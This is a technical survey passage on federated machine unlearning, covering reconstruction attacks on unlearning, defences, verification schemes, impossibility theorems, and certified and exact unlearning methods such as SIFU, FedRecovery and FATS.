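Zhang and colleagues recovered far more images at once, but their attacker has more help, being an auditor who owns a separate set of images and can work with the server to obtain gradients for them from both models. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, the recovered images were recognisable but not exact. The average squared error was about 0.021 after retraining and 0.022 after projected ascent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 15 per cent of the full brightness range.

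Retraining was vulnerable to attack in two of the studies, although it removes the data completely. The three-client example shows how this can happen. The original training settles at 6, the average of the three clients' best values. Retraining without C settles at 3, the average of A's and B's. Anyone who knows both results can calculate C's best value exactly, as 3 × 6 − 2 × 3 = 12.

A successful reconstruction shows that someone who sees the unlearning process, or keeps the old model, can learn about the removed data, but it does not prove that unlearning has failed. A formal guarantee about the new model alone would not prevent such a reconstruction.

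### Defences and their cost

Clients can make reconstruction harder by adding noise to their updates or leaving out the smallest entries. In Zhou and Zhu's experiments, leaving out 60 per cent of the entries largely prevented recovery but reduced the model's accuracy from 84.1 to 72.3 per cent. Adding noise at the level they recommend reduced it to 76.4 per cent. Lamri and colleagues also found that both defences blurred the recovered images and made the model less accurate.

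The same defences did little against the auditor. Leaving out 90 per cent of the entries raised the reconstruction error only from about 0.021 to 0.022, and adding noise raised it to 0.030. Zhang and colleagues instead replaced each entry in the proof with a random vector at right angles to it, which turned the recovered images into noise. This changes only the proof, so it does not affect the model's accuracy. The auditor checks only each entry's length, which the replacement is designed to keep.

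### Filtering the output

FedUP leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small filter between the layers that extract features from an input and the final layers that choose a class. To train the filter, clients cluster the features of their retained data and send the cluster centres to the server with added noise. The filter learns to let these features through so that the model still classifies them correctly. Features of the removed data should come out distorted, because the filter never learned to preserve them.

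On CIFAR-10, FedUP took 6.3 seconds and 11.5 MB of communication, compared with 936 seconds and 1,538 MB for retraining. Nan and colleagues say another advantage is that the server can restore the forgotten knowledge by removing the filter.

For the same reason, FedUP does not remove the data's influence from the model. Anyone with a copy of the original weights can bypass the filter, including the remaining clients, which need the unfiltered model to compute their features. The target client's data also still affects those features, because it helped train the layers that extract them. The added noise protects the retained records used to compute the cluster centres, but gives the target client no guarantee.

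A filter could still be useful if the operator keeps the weights secret and outsiders can only query the model. CNIL accepts output filters in some cases where retraining would be disproportionate. The filtered model would still have to behave like a retrained one, and on CIFAR-100 its membership score was 0.69, far from retraining's 0.26. Nan and colleagues describe FedUP as surpassing exact unlearning in effect, but it cannot forget better than retraining if retraining is the standard, because any difference is then an error.

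### Checks by the departing client

The target client usually has to trust that the server has deleted its data. Goswami and colleagues describe an earlier system, VeriFi, that gives clients a "right to verify" and lets them check for markers they have placed in the model. In their own system, PrivEraserVerify, each client adds a faint fingerprint to its updates during training. After unlearning, the client queries the model with marked data and accepts the deletion if the fingerprint's influence is below a threshold.

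A fingerprint has the same weakness as a backdoor, since it may disappear while the model still retains information from ordinary records. This is a particular concern in PrivEraserVerify, where the server adds noise during unlearning that could hide a faint signal. Goswami and colleagues report that the check succeeded on all their datasets. They do not report a trial in which the server skipped the deletion, so the results do not show whether the check would catch a dishonest server. They leave stronger protection in adversarial settings to future work.

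Proofs for an outside auditor can fail in a similar way. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues attack, the proof contains the difference between the old and new models' gradients on each removed record. The auditor accepts the proof if every difference is smaller than a set limit. But if the server has done nothing, the two models are identical and every difference is zero, so the proof passes. A useful check would have to compare the new model with a retrained one, which neither the client nor the auditor has.

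A dishonest server could also show the departing client one model and give everyone else another. Even if the client were sure it was testing the right model, it could not tell from the model's answers whether the server had kept the old model or the client's stored updates.

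## Theorems on what unlearning cannot achieve

A poor experimental result may only mean that an algorithm needs better settings, whereas a theorem can show that no settings would help, as long as its assumptions hold. Two theorems are especially relevant here, one about uneven client data and the other about the order in which the model was trained.

### The cost of losing an unusual client

Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning: A Perspective of Stability and Fairness*, a workshop paper, judge an unlearned model by three measures:

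- Verification is the model's excess loss on the remaining clients' data, compared with the best model for that data.
- Stability is about how much worse the model becomes for the original federation as a whole.
- Fairness is about how unequally unlearning changes the remaining clients' losses.

In the three-client example, training settles at 6 and retraining without C settles at 3. The table shows all three measures as the model moves from 6 to 3, and lower is better for each. Unfairness here is the distance between each remaining client's change in loss and the average change.

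| Model | Excess loss, remaining clients | Lost stability | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (original) | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 (halfway) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 (retrained) | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |

As the model approaches the retrained one, the first measure improves and the other two get worse. A's loss falls by 7.5 and B's by only 1.5, so the model becomes less fair even though no remaining client is worse off.

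The first two measures cannot both be small. Suppose the losses are strongly convex, curving upwards at a rate of at least μ. Write V for the excess loss on the remaining clients' data, S for the lost stability, w* for the original minimum and w_R for the retrained one. Each measure is then at least μ/2 times the squared distance from its own minimum, so the triangle inequality gives

√V + √S ≥ √(μ/2) · ‖w_R − w*‖

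In the example the left side is 2.12 in every row, which is exactly the limit.

Shao and colleagues prove a lower bound on lost stability. It grows with the target client's weight in the federation and with the squared gap between its gradient and the remaining clients' gradient. A simplified version for the retrained model shows where these two factors come from. Let p be the target client's share of the data. At w_R the remaining clients' gradient g_R is zero, so the gradient of the whole federation's loss is p(gᵤ − g_R). If L is the greatest curvature of that loss, then

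S ≥ (p²/2L) · ‖gᵤ − g_R‖²

For client C, p is 1/3, the two gradients are −9 and 0, and L is 1, so the bound is 81/18 = 4.5, matching the table. If C's data had resembled the others', the gap between the gradients would have been close to zero and C's departure would have had almost no effect. For the same gap, doubling a client's share of the data quadruples the bound.

This simplified bound applies to full retraining, so it describes the increase in loss caused by the deletion itself. The original federation's loss is measured partly on the target client's data, and a model that has never learned from that data will usually do worse on it. An operator who requires stability to stay unchanged is therefore requiring the deletion to have no effect. Under IID data the unavoidable increase is close to zero, so projected ascent itself caused the damage that ruined models there.

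Shao and colleagues also propose unlearning mechanisms that balance the three measures, and report that these work in experiments.

### A verification measure that does not test forgetting

The bounds assume strongly convex losses and an algorithm that fine-tunes the model on the remaining clients' data. They do not cover gradient ascent or FedEraser, which restarts from the untrained model.

Strong convexity matters most for the verification measure. With a strongly convex loss, only one model minimizes the loss on the remaining data, so a model with no excess loss must be the retrained one. A neural network can fit the same data in many ways. The original model may already fit the remaining data as well as a retrained one would, in which case it would pass verification before any unlearning.

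In one such case, from Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, continued training on CIFAR-10 produced a model about as accurate as a retrained one, but the departed client's backdoor still usually worked. The assumption of strong convexity limits FedRecover's convergence bound for much the same reason.

### Why training order matters

The second result, from *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025), concerns what the paper calls "local" unlearning methods, which use only gradients on the data to be forgotten. Plain gradient ascent is one such method. The paper argues that a local method that ignores the model's training history cannot match retraining for every order in which the model might have been trained.

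A version of the three-client example with only A and C illustrates the problem. Each client trains once, moving the model halfway to that client's best value, 2 for A and 12 for C. C then unlearns by gradient ascent with η = ½.

| | A trained first | C trained first |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 6.5 | 4 |
| After one ascent step | 3.75 | 0 |
| After two ascent steps | −0.4 | −6 |

Retraining with A alone gives 1 in both cases. The model comes closest to 1 after one ascent step if C trained first and after two if A trained first, so C cannot choose the right number of steps without knowing the order. The gap between the two models grows by half with every step, from 2.5 to 3.75 to 5.6.

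Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression, in which a model's predictions are weighted sums of its inputs. The model has more parameters than the data can determine and trains in two stages, each of which fits its own dataset while penalising movement away from the previous parameters. The halfway rule above is the simplest case.

Let X contain the inputs of the k examples to be forgotten and y their correct outputs. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error changes the parameters θ to

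θ + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

Now take two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, and let Δₜ be the difference between their parameters after t ascent steps. Subtracting one model's step from the other's cancels y and leaves

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

The matrix M stretches the difference in the directions that the forgotten data covers and leaves it unchanged in all others. The theorem shows that after some number of steps, the gap in predictions on a test set is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)ᵗ, where ρ is the average of the stretching rates in M, weighted by how the initial difference is spread over those directions.

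If ρ = 0.1, the factor after 50 steps is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The paper measures distance by the squared gap, for which the factor is about 13,800. Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because halving η halves ρ but about doubles the number of steps needed to cover a similar distance, and 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about 131.

Two unlearned models that are far apart cannot both be close to the same retrained model. If the squared distance between them is more than four times the permitted error, at least one of them must exceed that error. At least one would still end up far from its retrained model if retraining followed each model's own training order. That could give two different retrained models, but the gap between them would be fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing.

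The theorem's assumptions about the data are mild. The training data must come from continuous distributions, which makes it practically certain that the two orders produce different models and that gradient ascent will increase the difference. The test set must contain at least as many examples as the set to be forgotten.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers gradient ascent on linear regression and guarantees failure only after enough steps, so it does not rule out a short run that ends close enough to retraining for both orders. Yu and colleagues rely on experiments for neural networks and for local methods other than gradient ascent.

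### The same data in four different orders

The main experiments used five language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between about one and 14 billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned in four stages: instruction following, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last. The other three kept the same order, so retraining without the refusal stage would follow the same sequence in all four cases.

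Each model then unlearned the refusals. The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusing fell after one pass of gradient ascent, counting the trained refusal and 20 similar phrases. A higher number means more forgetting.

| Refusals learned | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
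| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

All five models forgot the refusals least when they had just learned them. In the largest Qwen model, refusals even became more likely on average. Yu and colleagues call this pattern a recency effect and say it held in all but one case across gradient ascent and two related methods, but their table shows two exceptions in 15 cases, both with the same method.

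The shape of the loss may explain part of the effect. A model that has just learned an answer usually gives it a high probability, and gradient ascent makes its smallest updates when that probability is high. But some of the Llama models had almost identical predictions before unlearning and still diverged, so the starting probability cannot fully explain the effect.

Training order also affected how unlearning changed the models' other abilities. After gradient ascent, the largest Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by as much as 22.5 percentage points or rose by as much as 5.9, depending on when it had learned the refusals.

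A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one phrase also removes others with the same meaning. A three-billion-parameter Llama model learned a refusal and two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 requests, in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the unsafe wordings. The other unsafe wording also became less likely only in the two orders where the model had first learned the wording it later unlearned.

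These results are strong evidence that order matters, but they show less precisely how much. Because the experiments were expensive, Yu and colleagues repeated the unlearning with several random seeds only for a small Qwen model. The differences between orders were clearest in the first few steps, after which the results varied more. They also did not retrain models for comparison, so the experiments show that the unlearned models differ from one another, but not how far each is from its target.

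*Form and Function* (2026) reports the opposite effect in its experiments, where recent data was easier to unlearn because it had not yet spread far into the optimiser's memory (the record of past steps that some training algorithms use to choose the next one). Yu and colleagues reset the optimiser between stages, which may account for the difference. In *Form and Function*, clearing the affected entries from the optimiser's memory did not complete the unlearning. Of the practical methods tested, replaying a stretch of the training history came closest to the correct state.

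### Adding the remaining data

Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the data to be kept, such as those that alternate ordinary training on it with gradient ascent on the data to be forgotten. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) found in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that these combined methods can fail for a different reason.

Suppose a fifth of a simple classifier's training data must be removed, and that fifth contains only one in 11 of the examples with a particular feature. The feature is then more common in the remaining data, so retraining gives it a larger weight. Gradient ascent instead lowers the weight, because it tries to reverse the effect of the removed examples.

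With a suitable penalty on large weights, the paper's formulas give the classifier a weight of 0.94 in the original model, 1.00 after retraining and 0.76 after combining ascent with ordinary training. Every step from 0.94 towards 0.76 takes the model further from the retrained one, so stopping early doesn't help and leaving the model alone would be better. This happens only for some proportions of departing data, and the analysis assumes a very simple kind of dataset, but it shows that using the remaining data is not enough to make ascent safe.

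Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also prove a bound relevant to IID federations. If the records to be forgotten are a random sample of 1,000 training records, the chance that a retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new data by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3 per cent. This bound quantifies the earlier warning about very low accuracy on removed data.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings of gradient ascent, alone or combined with ordinary training, either hardly changed the model or broke it. Some of the combined runs succeeded on one set of records, but removing 0.2 per cent of the data took about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

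### What a model would have to remember

A later theorem, more general than the one on training order, covers any procedure that receives only the trained model and the records to be forgotten. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that two datasets can produce exactly the same model yet require very different models after the same deletion.

Suppose several hospitals learn a cut-off for a blood test, set at the lowest value found in any patient with the disease. In one federation the two lowest values are 30 and 31, and in another they are 30 and 90. Both models are the number 30. If the patient with the value 30 asks for deletion, retraining gives 31 in the first federation and 90 in the second. A procedure that uses only the model and the deleted record gets the same input in both cases, so it cannot give the right answer in both.

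Randomized procedures have the same problem. Suppose N datasets give the same model but N widely separated retrained models. The procedure produces one distribution of outputs, which must stay close to all N retrained models at once, so it has to divide a total probability of 1 among N separate regions.

Radić and colleagues measure the remaining error by a number ε, similar to the one in certified unlearning. They also require the procedure to leave a model nearly unchanged when asked to delete nothing. Otherwise, a procedure that always returned the same useless model would qualify. With two datasets and one common version of their measure, ε must be at least 3.2 if the procedure meets this requirement 99 per cent of the time, and at least 7.8 if it meets it 99.99 per cent of the time. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no finite ε works for every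 dataset, even when only one record is deleted.

The procedure can succeed if the model itself stores enough information about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much information is needed in several simple cases. For a cut-off learned from 1,000 records with about a million possible values, an ordinary model carries about 10 bits about its data. It would need about 200 bits to support the exact deletion of up to 20 records. A model that must support deletion if no other records are kept may therefore have to memorise more about people than an ordinary model.

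*Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) had already set a limit on how many records an algorithm can unlearn if it stores nothing except the model. For n training records, d parameters and a permitted extra loss of a, the limit in the worst case is proportional to

nεa / √(d · log(1/δ))

With a million records, a million parameters, ε = 1, δ = one in a million and a = 0.1, the limit is about 27 records, ignoring a constant factor. It falls as models grow, and a single hospital could easily have more records than that.

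### How far the theorems reach into federated learning

None of the results on training order or on forgetting without other data was proved for federated learning, so applying them there is an inference. Federated rounds resemble training stages when different clients take part in each round. For example, one phone may have contributed only at the beginning, and another only shortly before its owner asked to leave. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) notes that changing participation makes it hard to reproduce past states of training exactly. The resemblance is much weaker when a few hospitals all take part in every round.

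A target client that runs plain gradient ascent on the final model, with no other information, is using a local method. The argument about training order should therefore apply at least roughly, so the right number of steps would depend on when the client and the others took part in training. If the recency effect also carries over, a client's contribution would be harder to unlearn immediately after the client made it. A federation could test this by having the same client leave at different times.

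Unlike the method in the theorem, projected ascent limits how far the model can move from a reference model. The gap between two models with different histories therefore cannot exceed the gap between their reference models plus twice the permitted distance, so it cannot keep growing exponentially. But each reference model comes from the last round of training and still depends on its training history.

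The theorem does not cover the full procedure, because recovery training uses the remaining clients' data. Recovery training may also reduce the differences that ascent has enlarged. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how the order of several deletion requests affects the final model. It shows that if every update shrinks the gap between different models by a fixed factor, the influence of distant history fades exponentially. In the example with A and C, each round of recovery with A halves the gap between the two models, so five rounds reduce it from 5.6 to about 0.2.

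Larger models need not behave like this. In the linear regression model, training on the remaining data changes the parameters only in directions that data covers. If ascent enlarged a difference in a direction that only the target client's data covers, recovery would leave that difference unchanged, however long it lasted. An unusual client is the most likely to have such data. Pan and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the effects of a model's history can survive recovery in neural networks, since backdoors that seemed to be gone returned during recovery.

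The impossibility results do not apply to FedEraser and FedRecover, because these methods use stored updates and the remaining clients' data. Radić and colleagues exclude methods with access to training logs, checkpoints or retained data. Their theorem implies that if a server has discarded its history and can no longer reach the remaining clients, no procedure can match retraining for every federation unless the model itself contains the missing information.

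## Methods with formal removal guarantees and their price

A method can formally guarantee removal by adding enough random noise to hide the difference between its model and one retrained without the target client's data. It can also do so by keeping only the parts of the old training run that the client's data did not affect. Noise makes the model less accurate, and reuse saves work only if much of the run did not involve that client.

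### What an (ε, δ) guarantee promises

Certified unlearning limits how much more likely any outcome may be after unlearning than after retraining. For every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model ∈ S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. S could be the set of all models that fail a certain backdoor test, or all models that reveal a certain patient's record, so the guarantee covers every possible test at once. Suppose 5 per cent of retrained models fail some test. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, at most 13.6 per cent of unlearned models can fail it. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000 and all of them could.

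Definitions of formal removal differ in what the unlearned model is compared with. In *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025), it must resemble the output of a "certifying algorithm" that has only the remaining data. That algorithm need not be ordinary retraining.

The usual way to meet the definition is to add Gaussian noise, a technique from differential privacy. Suppose a proof shows that the unlearned model lies within a distance D of the retrained one. The method then adds independent noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

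σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · D/ε

For δ = 10⁻⁵, ln(125,000) is 11.74. Doubling this and taking the square root gives 4.85, so σ is about 4.85 D/ε.

FedEraser and gradient ascent have no proven bound D on the distance between their models and a retrained one, so nobody can say how much noise would be enough to guarantee removal. FedEraser's experiments measure how closely its model resembles a retrained one, but that measurement requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Projected ascent limits the distance to its reference model, but the reference model may be far from the retrained one.

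Even with a bound, the noise can be destructive. In Chen and Shu's medical benchmark, the original and retrained classifiers were 0.35 units apart on average. If the bound D were 0.35 and ε were 1, every parameter would need noise with a standard deviation of 1.7. In a network with a million parameters, the noise would move the model by about 1,700 units, nearly 5,000 times the gap it is meant to hide.

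If a loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least λ, the distance from any model to the minimum is at most the length of the gradient at that model divided by λ. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) builds a certified method on this bound.

In the three-client example, FedEraser reaches 2 after two rounds. At 2, A's gradient is 0 and B's is −2, so their average is −1. With λ = 1, the model must therefore lie within 1 of the minimum for A and B, which is at 3. The remaining clients could check a model from gradient ascent in the same way. This check fails for a neural network because the gradient can be close to zero at many models, possibly including the original one.

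### SIFU: going back before adding noise

Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2024), in *SIFU*, keep the gap small by returning to an earlier model, from before the target client had much influence. SIFU stands for sequential informed federated unlearning, and it works as follows:

1. In every training round s, the server calculates how much the averaged update would change if it left out client c. Call the length of this change dₛ.
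2. The server combines these values into a sensitivity score for each client after n rounds:

Ψ(n, c) = Σₛ B^((n−s−1)K) · dₛ, summed over s = 0, …, n − 1

3. When client c leaves, the server finds the last round at which the client's score was no higher than Ψ* = εσ/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)).
4. It goes back to the shared model from that round and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.
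5. The remaining clients continue training from there. This cannot weaken the guarantee, because the new training does not use the target client's data.

K is the number of local training steps per round, and B is the factor by which one step can multiply the gap between two models. For strongly convex losses, B is below 1, so old differences fade. For convex losses, it is 1. For other smooth losses, it is 1 + ηβ, where β is the greatest curvature, so old differences may grow with every step.

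In the three-client example, leaving out C changes the average update by 1.5 in each of the first two rounds. The paper's formula gives B = 0.75, so C's score is 1.5 after the first round and 0.75 × 1.5 + 1.5 = 2.625 after the second. The true gaps between training with and without C are 1.5 and 2.25, so the score is a valid and fairly tight bound.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise would need a standard deviation of 7.3 after one round and 12.7 after two, while the model's correct value is about 2 or 3. If the standard deviation were limited to 1, the server would have to go back to the untrained model. SIFU therefore suits federations in which each client has little influence.

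SIFU also keeps past models, but it stores far fewer updates than FedEraser. The server needs the scores and, for each client, the last model with a score below the threshold. For 100 clients and the digit network from the storage example, these models take at most 665 MB. Each client can calculate its own dₛ from its local model and the new shared one, so the server doesn't need to read individual updates.

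The older models that the server keeps in case another client leaves are a privacy risk, because they have no added noise and may contain some of the departed client's influence. The guarantee covers the noisy model and anything trained from it, but not these saved models.

### How far SIFU's experiments match its proof

SIFU's experiments use ε = 10 and δ = 0.01. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, point out that the classical theorem behind the noise formula holds only for ε below 1. They also give an exact condition that works for any ε:

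Φ(D/2σ − εσ/D) − e^ε · Φ(−D/2σ − εσ/D) ≤ δ

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. At SIFU's settings, the classical formula gives σ = 0.311 D. Putting this into the exact condition gives a δ of about 0.041, four times the stated value. The correct noise level is about 0.350 D, 13 per cent more than the classical formula gives.

That error is easy to fix, but ε = 10 would still be a weak guarantee. Suppose an attacker knows both models before the noise is added, and the gap between them is as large as the threshold allows. At SIFU's settings, the attacker could tell which model a noisy copy came from about 95 per cent of the time. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this falls to 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. But the stricter setting requires about 16 times as much noise for the same gap. If the server kept the noise the same, it would have to return to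 a round where the score was 16 times lower, which could mean retraining from the start.

A more serious gap is that the proof requires B to be greater than 1 for neural networks, but Fraboni and colleagues set B = 1 throughout. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the step size was 0.01 and each client took five steps per round. If the curvature β were only 1, B would be 1.01, and after 200 rounds the first round's contribution to the score would have grown by a factor of about 20,000.

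Fraboni and colleagues defend their choice by measuring the gap between models trained with and without a client. The gap stayed below the score with B = 1 in every setting they tried, including some in which training failed. This is good evidence that the score is useful but not a proof, so the neural networks in these experiments have no certificate. The convex theorem applies at most to the logistic regression model used for MNIST, and its proof assumes that every client takes part in every round, whereas only ten of the 100 clients did so in the experiment.

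SIFU's practical results are still encouraging. The main tests used 100 clients with 100 records each and very uneven data. When unlearning time was limited, SIFU did best on four of the five datasets. When 30 clients left in three groups of ten, SIFU was on average 52 per cent faster, measured in rounds, than retraining at reaching a set accuracy on the remaining data. FedEraser needed 12 per cent more rounds than retraining.

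In one comparison, when the server added noise to the final model without first returning to an earlier version, further training always settled below the target accuracy.

### FedRecovery: correcting the final model

*FedRecovery* (2023) corrects the final model directly instead of returning to an earlier round, and the remaining clients don't have to do anything. For each round, the server computes how much the target client changed the averaged gradient, a quantity called the gradient residual. It then subtracts a weighted sum of these residuals from the final model and adds Gaussian noise.

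The weights matter because later training changes the effect of an earlier update. In the three-client example, C pushed the model up by an extra 1.5 in each of the first two rounds. The second round halved the effect of the first push, so the correct subtraction is 0.75 + 1.5, which takes the model from 4.5 to the retrained value of 2.25. The weighted subtraction works here because the losses are parabolas. In a neural network, later rounds can stretch, shrink or rotate the effect of an earlier update. A single weight per round cannot describe this, so the noise has to hide the remaining error.

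FedRecovery's guarantee does not assume convexity, so it is one of the few to address neural networks. But a bound for such models must normally allow for small differences that grow during later training, as SIFU's formula does, so the necessary noise may be large. Pan and colleagues found that backdoors still worked at least half the time on Fashion-MNIST after FedRecovery. A guarantee with a small ε would rule this out if retraining removes the backdoor.

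The server must also be able to identify the target client's updates. A later review of the paper, also titled *FedRecovery* (2025), points out that this fails under homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with updates it cannot read. The review suggests that the target client could instead resend its old updates, encrypted and with their signs reversed. This would subtract the old updates without revealing them, but it would not correct other clients' later updates.

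### Certified removal without a server

In a decentralised federation, clients send their models directly to their neighbours and average what they receive. After enough rounds, every client's influence has spread almost evenly across the network. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, from January 2026, uses this even spread to calculate one correction that all clients can apply.

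The correction is a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where its minimum has moved. Suppose one of N clients leaves. Let g be the gradient of its loss at the trained model and H the average matrix of second derivatives for the remaining clients. The correction is

(1/(N − 1)) · H⁻¹g

In the three-client example, training settles at 6, where C's gradient is −6. H is 1, so the correction is −3 and moves the model to 3, exactly the value retraining would give. When the losses are not quadratic, the step leaves some error, and the departing client adds noise to mask it.

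The paper works out the error for the deletion of individual records. If every client removes m of its n records, the error is at most

2ML²m²/(λ³n²)

L limits the size of the gradients and M limits how quickly the curvature changes. The loss must be strongly convex, with a curvature of at least λ, and the bound grows quickly as λ shrinks. If L and M are both 1 and each client deletes a tenth of its records, the bound is 0.02 for λ = 1 but 20,000 for λ = 0.01. An operator can raise λ by adding a penalty on large parameters, but this also changes the model the clients train.

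The proof contains a mistake in the amount of noise. Each client adds noise with the standard deviation that the Gaussian formula requires, but the network averages the noise from N clients. Averaging divides the standard deviation by √N, so with ten clients the final noise is about a third of what the theorem requires. Each client would have to add √N times as much.

Removing whole clients also has a problem. The paper presents it as a corollary without a separate proof and has clients apply the correction as they do for records, where each client adds only 1/N of the correction it receives. Taken literally, this would move the model in the example from 6 to 5 instead of 3. The extra factor of 1/N is probably unintended, because the client formula already divides by N − 1.

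Storing H as a full matrix would take about 11 TB per client for the digit network, so the paper replaces it with an approximation based on the Fisher information, which takes about as much space as the model. The guarantee applies to the approximation only where it matches H.

In the experiments, ten clients divided CIFAR-10 with α = 0.3, and each removed a tenth of its records. When the clients formed a ring, the method reached 45.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.7 per cent for retraining. When they were connected at random, it reached 47.5 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for retraining. The theorem does not cover these results because the model was ResNet-18, whose loss is not strongly convex. On MNIST, with logistic regression, the method matched retraining. The largest time saving was 97 per cent.

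### Exact unlearning by reusing the old run

Exact unlearning requires ε and δ to be zero, which sounds as if it should always mean full retraining. Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, showed how to avoid this in many cases. Their method depends on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same set of outcomes:

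TV(P, Q) = max over all sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

A training algorithm is ρ-TV-stable if adding or removing one record changes the distribution of its final model by at most ρ in total variation distance. For whole clients, the same bound applies to adding or removing one client.

Suppose training can produce only three models, X, Y and Z. With the target client, their probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Without it, they are 60, 40 and 0 per cent. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 20 points, which equals the probability of Z. If training produced X or Y, the server can keep the model. If it produced Z, the server replaces it with X or Y with equal probability. The final probabilities are then 60 and 40 per cent, the same as after retraining, although the server changes the model in only one case out of five.

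This procedure, called a coupling, lets the server achieve exact unlearning while replacing the model for only a fraction ρ of requests. In practice nobody knows the probabilities of all possible models, so the training algorithm has to use randomness in a way that makes the affected cases easy to recognise.

Greater stability makes training less accurate. For convex losses, one of Ullah and colleagues' bounds on the extra training loss is proportional to 1/√(ρn), where n is the number of records and ρ is the share of requests that need retraining. Reducing that share from 100 to 1 per cent therefore makes the bound ten times as large. Their unlearning procedure also works for neural networks, but the loss bound does not cover them.

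### FATS: most clients never take part

FATS, the method from Tao and colleagues, applies this idea to federated averaging. In each round, the server draws a few clients at random, and each of them draws small batches of records. The server records who took part. When a client leaves, there are two possibilities:

- If the server never drew the client, the model stays as it is.
- If it did, the server returns to the start of the first round in which the client took part and repeats training from there without it.

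The result is exact because the rounds before that point did not use the client's data, so they follow the same probabilities as rounds trained without the client. The guarantee also covers the saved records of training. "Retraining" here means running FATS again, not ordinary federated averaging.

The price lies in how rarely the server may draw a client. For M clients, R rounds and a client stability of ρ, FATS draws

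K = ρM/R

clients in each round. Over the whole of training it makes KR = ρM draws, so each client takes part on average only ρ times. With 1,000 phones, 50 rounds and ρ = 0.25, the server draws five phones per round. Any particular phone has a 22 per cent chance of ever taking part, and the other 78 per cent of deletion requests need no work because those phones contributed nothing.

This is reasonable for a very large federation but not for a small one. Ten hospitals with ρ = 0.5 could take only five turns between them, so at least half would never contribute. If the server instead drew one hospital in each of 100 rounds, almost every hospital would take part early, and removing one that had done so would mean repeating nearly all of the training.

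A second parameter, the record stability ρₛ, limits how often FATS uses individual records. If it is below 1, each record enters training less than once on average, whereas neural networks usually go through their training data many times. Tao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls to a level proportional to 1/√(ρₛMN), where N is the number of records per client. Training therefore gets close to a flat point of the loss, which need not be a good model. The more uneven the data, the fewer local steps clients may take between messages.

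The proof of exact unlearning needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. Convergence requires a smooth loss, but the loss need not be convex and client data can be uneven. Tao and colleagues report that FATS matched the test accuracy of standard federated training on six datasets. The server stores the shared models and lists of participants, and clients keep their batches and local models. A simpler version can skip storing most of this history and retrain from the beginning whenever a deletion affects the model.

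### Storing updates as seeds and numbers

In October 2026, Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization*, extended exact unlearning to a form of training that does not calculate gradients. A client moves the model a small distance μ in a random direction z and then the same distance in the opposite direction. The difference in loss gives an estimate of the slope:

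g = (ℓ(w + μz) − ℓ(w − μz)) / 2μ

For client A at w = 3, with z = 1 and μ = 0.1, the two losses are 0.605 and 0.405. Their difference divided by 0.2 is 1, which equals A's gradient there. When the model has many parameters, each pair of losses gives the slope in only one direction, so the client repeats the measurement in several directions.

A computer can recreate a random direction from its seed, the short number that starts the random generator. The clients share a fixed pool of seeds, so an update is just one number per seed. With 4,000 seeds, an update takes about 16 kB, compared with 16 GB for a full update to a language model with eight billion parameters, so even a long training history takes little storage.

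The simpler of the paper's two methods works like FATS at the record level. It keeps everything up to the first step that used the deleted record and reruns training from that step on.

The other method also adds Gaussian noise to the updates, which sometimes lets it keep a step that used the deleted record. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and deletion would shift the centre of an update by 0.2. The old and new distributions overlap by 92 per cent, so a coupling can keep the old update with that probability. If the update is rejected, the method reflects it to obtain a valid draw from the new distribution and reruns training from that step. The chance of keeping every update falls as the record affects more steps, to about 44 per cent for ten updates with the same overlap.

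Yin and colleagues prove that both methods are exact. In their experiments, which included language models, the methods took up to 56.1 per cent less time than retraining. Both cover the deletion of records but not of whole clients.

### Which guarantees cover deep networks and whole clients

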